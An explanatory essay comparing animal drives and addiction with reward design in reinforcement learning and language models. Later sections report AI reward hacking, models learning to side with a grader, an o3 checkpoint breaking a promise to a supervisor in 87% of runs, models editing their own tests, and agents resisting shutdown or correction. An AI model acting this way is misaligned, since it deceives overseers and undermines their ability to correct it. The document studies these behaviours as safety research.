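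Most people who try a drug do not become addicted either. Using a US survey from the early 1990s, Anthony, Warner and Kessler estimated that about 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had become dependent on it at some point, compared with about 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. The figures include only people who chose to try each drug, so they don't show what would happen if everyone took it.

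Many people never try the most addictive drugs, even though they expect them to feel good. *Reward Function Design* explains this as a conflict between the reward function and the value function. The reward function would score the drug highly, but the value function's estimate can include what the person knows about addiction and its effects on work and family. Unless they take the drug, they don't get the reward that would correct that estimate.

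Some people go further and change the reward itself. Someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes counts both the avoidance and the medication as goal misgeneralization, because the person's values no longer match their innate reward function. He applies the term even to sensible decisions like these because he is taking the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function. That programmer would find it hard to predict the goals of a system that edits its own rewards.

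### Imitations that beat the original

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In experiments published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. The pecking response only had to work on real parents to evolve, and nothing in a chick's normal surroundings penalized a stronger response to something else.

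In Tinbergen's earlier experiments on the color of the spot, chicks pecked more at a black spot than a red one. He suspected that they had grown used to the red-spotted model because they had seen it more often, so he adjusted the figures, but he left the adjustment out of his later accounts. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 with equal exposure to each color and found that chicks did prefer red. Jack Hailman's work on laughing gulls in the 1960s showed that the detector also improves with experience. New hatchlings responded readily to crude models, but after several days in the nest they favored realistic ones.

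Experience doesn't always correct the mistake in time. In a 1983 paper, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described finding male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. The males stayed on the bottles until the researchers removed them, and ants attacked one while he was trying to mate. A male gets no offspring from a bottle, but he seems unable to sense this at the time.

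Human tastes have a similar weakness. A preference for sweet and fatty food helped people find calories when they were scarce, but manufacturers can now combine sugar and fat in concentrations that rarely occur in nature. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* reports that tasty food can make people eat when they don't need energy, and that its effect is sometimes strongest when they are already full. The gut's delayed check can detect that saccharin lacks calories, but this doesn't help with a doughnut, which does contain them. Still, a doughnut has to pass through the stomach, so fullness eventually limits a meal, whereas it can't limit stimulation through an electrode.

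An innate rule can also fail when its detector works perfectly. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Chen and Macosko describe how climate change has shifted plant growth relative to the calendar, while caribou still migrate by day length. A more accurate sense of day length would not help, because the relationship between day length and food has changed. The lambs raised by goats had a related problem, since their learning rule relied on a mother of their own species.

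### What limits the damage

These failures are common, yet most animals eat, mate and avoid danger reasonably well. Some of the things that protect them would not protect a much more capable learner.

Satiety limits how much an animal can gain from any one reward, so a full animal has little reason to look for an exploit that provides more food. But this limit works only if the animal has to meet the need to get the reward. An AI system that could write directly to its reward signal could get reward without meeting any need, like the rats with hypothalamic electrodes. If it could instead hold its energy sensor at the set point, the sensor would always read full and the system would have no reason to recharge.

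Competing drives interrupt a harmful pursuit by making something else more urgent. They fail when one reward is strong enough to override the rest, as hypothalamic stimulation overrode hunger. A capable system might also find an exploit that satisfies several drives at once, particularly if all their signals pass through hardware it can modify.

Wild animals are probably protected most by how rarely they encounter things that exploit flaws in their innate rewards. People implanted the electrodes that rats use to stimulate themselves, and people made the bottles that beetles try to mate with. Scarcity would protect a capable learner least, because it can try more strategies. If one strategy in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward, a learner that tries 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a learner that tries 100,000 almost certainly will. People have already removed much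 of this protection for themselves by refining sugar, distilling alcohol and purifying drugs.

Foresight improves with capability. A system that understands its own training could recognize that exploiting its reward would change its values, and avoid doing so, as people avoid heroin. But this foresight protects whatever values the system currently has. That helps the developers if those are the values they intended, but otherwise it gives the system a reason to resist correction. The system also has to recognize the danger before it first tries the exploit, because after that the reward would start to change its values.

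Foresight is the only one of these protections that clearly gets stronger as the learner does, and developers have the least control over it. Satiety still helps because it reduces what the system can gain from an exploit, but developers would also have to keep the system from reaching the reward signal.

### Changing a drive from outside

GLP-1 drugs offer a rare chance to see how changing an innate drive affects adults who have already learned what to want. GLP-1 is a hormone made in the small intestine and parts of the brain. Doctors use drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, to treat diabetes and obesity. Patients taking these drugs have also reported drinking less alcohol.

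The first randomized trial of a GLP-1 drug in people seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder tested exenatide, an older drug of this type, in 127 patients. Heavy drinking days did not fall overall, but in an exploratory analysis, patients with obesity drank less. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested semaglutide in 108 people with both alcohol use disorder and obesity, all of whom were offered cognitive behavioral therapy. After 26 weeks, the share of days with heavy drinking had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. The adjusted difference was an estimated 13.7 points, with a plausible range from 5.4 to 22.0.

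This is good evidence of a benefit in people with obesity. The researchers used blindfolds and headphones to hide which injection participants received, but semaglutide caused more stomach and bowel symptoms, so some participants may have guessed which one they got.

Other trials had similar but mixed results. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025) found that low doses reduced craving and some measures of drinking in a two-month trial of 48 people who were not seeking treatment. In a trial published in July 2026, semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking days, but the trial missed its main target, a laboratory measure of craving triggered by alcohol cues (AJMC, 2026). The researchers cautioned that the result may not apply to people who drink for relief rather than reward (Psychiatric News, *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption*).

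The effect may extend to other drugs. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and risk of substance use disorders*, studied more than 600,000 US veterans with type 2 diabetes. Those who started a GLP-1 drug were 14% to 25% less likely to develop various substance use disorders than those who started another kind of diabetes drug. That is about one to six fewer cases per 1,000 people over three years, according to Epocrates' *GLP-1 drugs tied to lower risk of substance use disorders* (2026). Most of the veterans were older white men, and they were not randomly assigned to a drug, so the study can't establish that the drugs caused the difference.

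*Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey is even weaker evidence because it relied on self-reports.

It is unclear which part of the brain's reward system these drugs change. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the GLP-1 receptor, but so do cells in the nucleus accumbens and hippocampus, which belong to the learning subsystem. Exenatide reduced the response to alcohol cues in reward-related brain areas, but semaglutide tablets reduced drinking without a clear effect on cue-triggered craving. The drugs might make alcohol less rewarding, weaken learned cues for it, or both.

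The patients in the Copenhagen trial had also asked for help, so their learned values already favored drinking less. Developers repairing a flawed drive in an AI system could not count on the same cooperation, because a system that had come to value the exploit itself would have a reason to resist the repair.

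## Artificial agents with several bounded drives

Satiety and competing drives keep most animals from pursuing any one reward too far. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, note that no organism tries to take in as much food or water as it can. A standard reinforcement learning program does something close to maximizing its score. Some AI safety researchers would therefore give artificial agents several drives, each with its own set point. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, summarize the argument that goals with an optimal range lower the stakes of each objective and give an agent less reason to go to extremes.

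### Dividing ten units

Suppose an agent divides 10 units of a resource between two purposes, giving $a$ units to the first and $b$ to the second. A linear score might be $1.1a+b$. A bounded score with a set point of 5 for each purpose would be $-(5-a)^2-(5-b)^2$.

| Division | Linear score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|
| All to $a$ | 11 | −50 |
| 5 to each | 10.5 | 0 |
| All to $b$ | 10 | −50 |

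Under the linear score, an agent with a slight preference for $a$ neglects $b$ entirely. The bounded score is much less sensitive to small errors in the weights. If the agent has only 8 units and the designer multiplies the first term by 1.1, the agent gives about 4.05 units to $a$ and 3.95 to $b$.

Suppose the agent can raise its sensor reading for $a$ without supplying any. Under the linear score, it can gain an unlimited amount this way. Under the bounded score, the first term is −25 at a reading of 0 and never exceeds 0, so the agent can gain at most 25. An agent that already has 5 of each gains nothing. But an agent short of $a$ may still fake the reading if that is easier than supplying $a$.

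Diminishing returns alone don't provide this limit. The score $\ln a+\ln b$ also leads to an even split, but it has no maximum, so an agent that inflates one reading a millionfold gains 13.8 points.

### Securing a set point

A bounded drive can still give an agent a reason to accumulate power. Imagine an agent that gets 25 points for each year its battery stays charged and none for a year with a power failure. With one power supply, the risk of a failure is 10% a year, and each additional supply cuts that risk by a factor of ten.

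| Number of supplies | Yearly risk of failure | Points per year gained by adding the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0225 |

The gains from extra supplies shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that can add supplies without losing points will keep adding them. If each supply takes away 0.1 points, an agent that plans one year ahead stops at three, and one that plans 100 years ahead without discounting stops at five. The agent may also resist being switched off, since that could leave its battery uncharged.

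A set point therefore works better alongside a penalty for acquiring resources. Another option is to limit how hard the system optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for doing this.

### What the drives leave out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what can happen when an objective omits something people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes and increases with each one it includes.

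If such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could get a higher score by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using what that frees up to increase one that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. The table adds a starting point and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

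| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | System's score | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system makes people better off, which could convince its designers that the objective is sound. It then makes people worse off than they were at the start.

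A second theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, continued optimization will eventually push people's welfare below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neither theorem covers a drive with a set point, because its score doesn't always increase. With set points of 5 for revenue and engagement, the system could stop at the best possible total. With set points of 7, at most 1 unit each would remain for diversity and well-being if the system split the remainder evenly, and the total would fall back to 16. Even with the right set points, the objective doesn't protect the omitted attributes. The system would have an incentive to damage the community if doing so made revenue slightly easier to maintain.

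Additional drives help only if they cover something the others leave out. Ten drives based on clicks, viewing time and other measures of revenue would still leave out well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent could keep all omitted attributes at their current levels, though that is difficult if nobody has listed them. Alternatively, people could keep updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and if people remain able to make them. An animal's drives do something similar automatically, since its largest deficit usually gets the most weight, but this works only for needs that have a drive.

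### One learner or several

Agents that regulate themselves are an old idea. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) compares its simulated agent to robots from the 1950s that had to find charging stations. It also cites an experiment by Yoshida and colleagues in which a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behavior. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers later work in which Yoshida's group trained robots with homeostatic rewards.

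A robot has to meet all its needs with one body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the example of a robot that has to charge itself, control its temperature, replace worn parts and do the housework. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, a robot called Mini has deficits that stand for fatigue, hunger, thirst and boredom. It has to learn which of four actions matters most when several deficits are high, even though each reward comes at least three minutes after its cue.

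Designers can handle several needs by combining them into a single reward for one learner, or by training a separate learner for each need. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches. The agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places, and could see only the nearest squares. Each agent had four internal quantities that started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Moving onto a resource raised the matching quantity.

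The single learner was a neural network that estimated the value of each move, using the homeostatic reward for all four needs together. The modular agent had four smaller networks, which together had about as many adjustable connections as the single network. Each network learned from one need. The agent added up their estimates and chose the move with the highest sum.

The single learner needed a long initial period of random exploration to do well, while the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that whichever need currently controls the agent takes the other learners to places they would not have chosen, so they explore without any special incentive.

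Halfway through the agents' 30,000-step lives, the researchers fixed one quantity at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agents kept the other three quantities stable, while the single learners did not and showed no clear recovery.

Part of this second advantage may come from the reward formula. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four deviations. If the other quantities are at their set points, correcting a deviation of 1 normally earns a reward of 1. With one quantity stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns

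$$\sqrt{15^4+1}-\sqrt{15^4}\approx 0.002.$$

The single learner therefore lost nearly all its reward for meeting the remaining needs, while the separate learners' rewards for those needs stayed the same. A fairer test would give the single learner a drive that adds up the four needs.

In a later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex and changing environments* (2023), the same group tested more environments. Modular agents again coped better with change, and they still maintained their internal quantities well as the number of needs grew.

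Separate learners can also produce a stalemate. Suppose three resources lie in different directions at equal distances, and each learner values moving toward its own resource at 10, waiting at 9 and moving away at 8.1. Moving toward any one resource gets a total of 10 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 26.2, while waiting gets 27. The agent waits, and on the next step it faces the same choice. This happens because each learner's values are calculated as if it will control the next move. Animals reduce this problem by persisting with one drive for a while. Dulberg and colleagues propose adding a learner that adjusts the weight of each drive.

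### Language models asked to keep a balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could pursue bounded goals over many steps. They gave four simple tasks to two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the full history, including a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

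Both models usually kept a single quantity near its target but had more trouble with two. In this task, a model gained 1 point for each unit it consumed and lost 10 points per unit of deviation when a quantity was more than 10 units from its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for 41 steps, then let one rise more than 200 units too high. In another, it kept increasing its consumption until it took 325 units in a single step. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target, so the model was gaining about 300 points for consumption and losing about 110,000 for excess.

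Another task closely resembled the ten-unit example. The models could distribute up to 10 units per step between two purposes, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first purpose from step 11 onward. Even before the penalty, its 10 units in the last step earned only about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 if given to the second purpose. A hint that balance was necessary improved results but did not eliminate the failures.

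The models also did badly by the stated rewards, so these failures aren't reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have fallen back on maximizing a single quantity, or may have continued patterns in their own earlier replies. The logs give some support to the second explanation. In the run with runaway consumption, GPT-4o mini's replies included the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. In a third task, harvesting a renewable resource, it repeated 2, 3, 4 for dozens of steps.

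The selected logs show that such failures occur, but the paper gives no overall failure rates, and the results may not apply to newer models. More importantly, the models only read about the rewards and weren't trained on them, so describing a bounded goal to a model may not be enough to make it behave as though it had a bounded drive. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training models on rewards with diminishing returns or set points. They note that a 2022 method from Anthropic used linear weights to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, but they haven't tested whether such weights cause these failures.

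### Searching for a reward

Animals' drives evolved by trial and error, and researchers have searched for artificial rewards in the same way. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One evaluated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from changes in that evaluation. The researchers did not specify what the creatures should value. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to survive longer than those that could only do one.

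Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for the best reward in a small world called Hungry Thirsty. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) later adapted this world in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The designer wants the agent to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. Food and water are in different corners.

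The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. This encouraged the agent to drink, although the designer cared only about hunger. Animals' drives similarly reward steps toward survival and reproduction, such as tasting something sweet or being near a companion.

Rewarding a step toward a goal can also prevent an agent from reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal but then needs 1,000 steps to reach it again. Reaching the goal repeatedly averages only about 0.1 points per step, so if the agent gets 5 points per step for waiting just short of the goal, it scores more by waiting.

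Booth and colleagues saw experts make this mistake. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns ten steps after a drink. The agent loses about 5 points if it goes to eat once and comes back, but earns almost 6 if it spends the same time at the water, so its best strategy is to keep drinking and never eat.

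53% of the experts submitted rewards that failed to specify the task in at least some layouts. Most had ranked the states by how good each seemed, without considering how the points would add up.

Designers can reward progress without creating this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding

$$\gamma\Phi(\text{next})-\Phi(\text{current})$$

to a reward does not change which behavior is best. Here $\Phi$ is any bounded score for how promising a state is. As with the homeostatic reward, the agent loses points if it slips back, so it can't profit by going in circles.

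### Does a reward work for another learner?

Animals with the same drives learn different models of the world. The closest artificial test of this is to give several learners the same reward function, as Booth and colleagues did with 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. They trained ten agents on each function and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger, then changed one of the learner's settings and ranked the functions again.

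The two rankings had little in common, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. One reward function produced about 94,000 hunger-free steps out of a possible 400,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. The team also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had written, and the agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

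The discount factor partly explains these results. An agent that gives less weight to future rewards may have a different best strategy under the same reward function, so changing the discount factor can change the task. Many of the 5,196 functions also specified the task badly. But even some valid ones worked well with one algorithm and poorly with another. For two of the four algorithms, the best reward function gave 1 point for each step without hunger and no bonus for drinking.

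The experts also tended to fit their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that worked much better than the submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. Nearly all had added rewards beyond the designer's goal, although the available algorithms could learn without them.

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as code and revise them based on how well agents trained with them performed. These rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. But an automated search, too, may select rewards that suit one learning algorithm if it tests every candidate with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend optimizing the reward and the learner together, since automated methods often settle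 on a reward before they adjust anything else.

There is also evidence that rewards can carry over. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) refined a reward function over many simulated lifetimes. The reward function still worked when they gave it to a different kind of learner and when they changed what the agent's actions did.

Animals face an easier version of this problem than the agents in Booth and colleagues' experiments. Mice learn different things with nearly the same machinery, and natural selection has tested their drives on a vast number of individuals in varied surroundings. Developers could imitate this by testing each candidate reward with several learners in many environments, and choosing one that works reasonably well in all of them over one that works best in a single case. They would still need a reliable measure of success. In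 Hungry Thirsty they can count the steps without hunger, but many real tasks have no measure that simple.

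## Language models: rewards that read internal states and limits on updating

Measuring whether an answer is honest or helpful is much harder than counting steps without hunger. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, in stages whose order is nearly the reverse of an animal's.

### Concepts first, rewards later

In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous amount of text. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes how developers moved from training on almost anything on the web to choosing their text carefully. Removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other junk shrank one collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Predicting text about chess or grief requires some representation of each, so a pretrained model has a broad world model before anyone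 rewards it.

Rewards come in the next stage, post-training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the reward model then takes the place of the environment, scoring the language model's answers as it trains. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

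$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time.

A program can grade some tasks without human judgment, by running a model's code against tests or comparing its answer to a math problem with the known solution. Developers call training on these grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, modern post-training mixes several reward functions with further training to imitate example answers, typically to keep the model from forgetting earlier skills.

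The genome has to specify an animal's rewards before its cortex has learned any concepts, whereas a developer can wait until a model has learned concepts in pretraining. If they want an AI to value trees, as in Turner's example, they can give the model texts about trees, find the internal activity that goes with them, and build a reward from it. This makes the grounding problem much easier for developers than for evolution.

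But a pretrained model also knows things that a newborn animal doesn't. A mouse never learns that it has a hypothalamus, while a language model may have read about reward models and about people cheating on tests before any reward model scores it.

### Is the objective too simple?

Chen and Macosko suggest that the alignment problem may be one of "architectural under-specification". Brains have many opposing drives that limit one another, while developers typically align a model after its initial training by fine-tuning it on human preferences. Chen and Macosko note that this fine-tuning often lowers the model's scores on some benchmarks, even as people rate it more useful and safer.

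This is only partly true of training in 2026, because the objective is hard to call simple. A reward model is a large network that can learn to penalize rudeness, padding and dangerous advice without anyone listing them. Developers also write down principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge checks each answer against written criteria.

It still differs from a set of drives because developers usually combine the scores into one number before the model learns from them, and a criterion's importance rarely changes as a need grows or fades. Most graders also look only at what the model writes or does, so several graders can miss the same problem. If Chen and Macosko are right that something is missing, it is probably independent evidence about the model more than a longer list of standards.

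### Turning internal activity into a reward

Developers can get some of that evidence from a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. To build a probe for truthfulness, a developer collects statements that people have labeled true or false, runs them through the model and records the activations $h$ at the last word. The developer then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

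$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. To use the probe as a reward, the developer computes $s$ for each new answer and trains the model to increase it, usually alongside other rewards.

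Training a probe takes surprisingly few labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted probes to a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge answers to science questions. It reports results in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each possible verdict equally, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common verdict.

| Probe | Training questions | Macro-F1 |
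|---|---|---|
| Linear, last word | 50 | 0.767 |
| Linear, last word | 100 | 0.805 |
| Linear, last word | 1,000 | 0.834 |
| Small neural network, last word | 1,000 | 0.840 |
| Linear, average over all words | 1,000 | 0.761 |

The small neural network did hardly better than the linear probe, so a linear probe could read most of the useful information. The researchers used a linear probe as the main reward in their reinforcement learning experiments, fitting it to only 450 responses and checking it on 50 more. However, this probe reads the judge's activations, not those of the model being trained. In Byrnes's terms, the reward is still behaviorist because it depends only on what the model being trained writes.

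Other work reads the model's own internal states. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for reward-related signals inside models, and cites earlier evidence that a linear probe can predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be correct. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using internal features to supervise open-ended tasks, where automatic checks are hardest to write.

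A probe could also score plans. *Reward Function Design* describes an imaginary AI that rates each plan by how well it fits two learned concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second concept covers what happens during the plan as well as its outcome, so a plan to seize control and later give it back would fit badly even though its final state would be acceptable. A pretrained model probably already has some version of both concepts. But the probe would have to detect them correctly in plans unlike those it was trained on, and a model may learn to score well on a probe without having the property it measures.

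Developers can avoid training against a probe by using it only to monitor the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes two examples from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

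### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

A linear probe resembles one of Byrnes's short-term predictors. Both compute a weighted sum of learned activity, and both find the relevant activity by training. But an innate detector keeps correcting the predictor throughout life, while a developer typically fits a probe only once, so the probe can go out of date as the model changes during training.

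If training rotates the direction that represents a concept in the model's activations by an angle $\theta$, a probe fixed on the old direction picks up only $\cos\theta$ of the signal. That is 94% at 20 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes can keep working after a model changes substantially. Distilled models learn by imitating the output of other models. In an early run of the project, their activations had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the original models, where 1 means the same direction. That run also included models trained by reinforcement learning, whose cosines were at least 0.9998. The probe worked equally well on them, but the paper doesn't count this as evidence that probes keep working after a change, because these models had hardly changed. How well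 probes would work in much longer reinforcement learning runs remains uncertain.

Developers could refit the probe as training goes on, but they would need new labels, and no sensor shows whether a model is honest the way a rat's tongue shows whether a prediction of salt was right. They can, however, ask questions for which they know both the true answer and what the model believes. They could update the probe only on those cases and rely on it to generalize to the rest. This resembles Byrnes's account of spiders, in which a predictor learns while a spider is visible and then also responds to spiders out of sight.

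### A penalty for moving away from the starting point

Developers can also limit how far rewards change a model. A standard method keeps a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalizes the trained model for departing from it. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the trained model does. Training then tries to maximize

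$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible $p$, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every answer. Differentiating with respect to $p(y)$ gives

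$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\text{constant},$$

and solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model uses an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and the exploit earns 5 points more than any other answer. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the exploit's relative weight by $e^5$, or about 148. Its share of answers becomes 0.148/(0.148 + 0.999), or 13%. The table also shows an exploit that the reference model uses once in a million answers.

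| $\beta$ | Final share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 | Final share of an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The penalty therefore works well against rare exploits with modest payoffs, but a small change in its strength can make an exploit dominate the model's outputs. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every difference in reward, so a bounded reward makes the penalty more reliable. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may end well before reaching it.

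The penalty also applies equally to exploits and good ideas. If the reference model produces an elegant proof once in 1,000 attempts, and the proof earns 5 extra points, its share also rises to 13%. If developers weaken the penalty to get more proofs, they also get more exploits.

A young finch's target song becomes fixed while its singing keeps improving. The closest equivalent in a language model is a reward model or probe that stays fixed while the model learns. A penalty for departing from the starting model instead restrains the behavior itself, as if the finch were penalized for sounding different from its first babbling.

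It also applies to every answer, however good the evidence behind the reward. The gate in Byrnes's theory blocks updates only when innate evidence is missing. Developers could imitate this gate by skipping the update whenever several graders disagree, or whenever a task has no trustworthy check. The model would then learn less from mistaken rewards, but it would learn nothing from many of the hardest tasks.

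### Learning what the grader wants

In the video game where agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin, both goals earned the same reward during training. A similar ambiguity can arise when a language model is trained with a grader, the process that scores its answers. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking.

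Since the two tendencies usually produce the same behavior, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, which said that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

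$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't})-R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, though the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

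They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. The later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

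| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was mostly honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. This fits Byrnes's argument that rewards for visible behavior can teach an AI to care about the reward instead of the behavior. Training on flawed graders seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code. On one coding-style measure, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

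The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and they may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked well. Olmo's training may also have been too different from o3's to produce the tendency.

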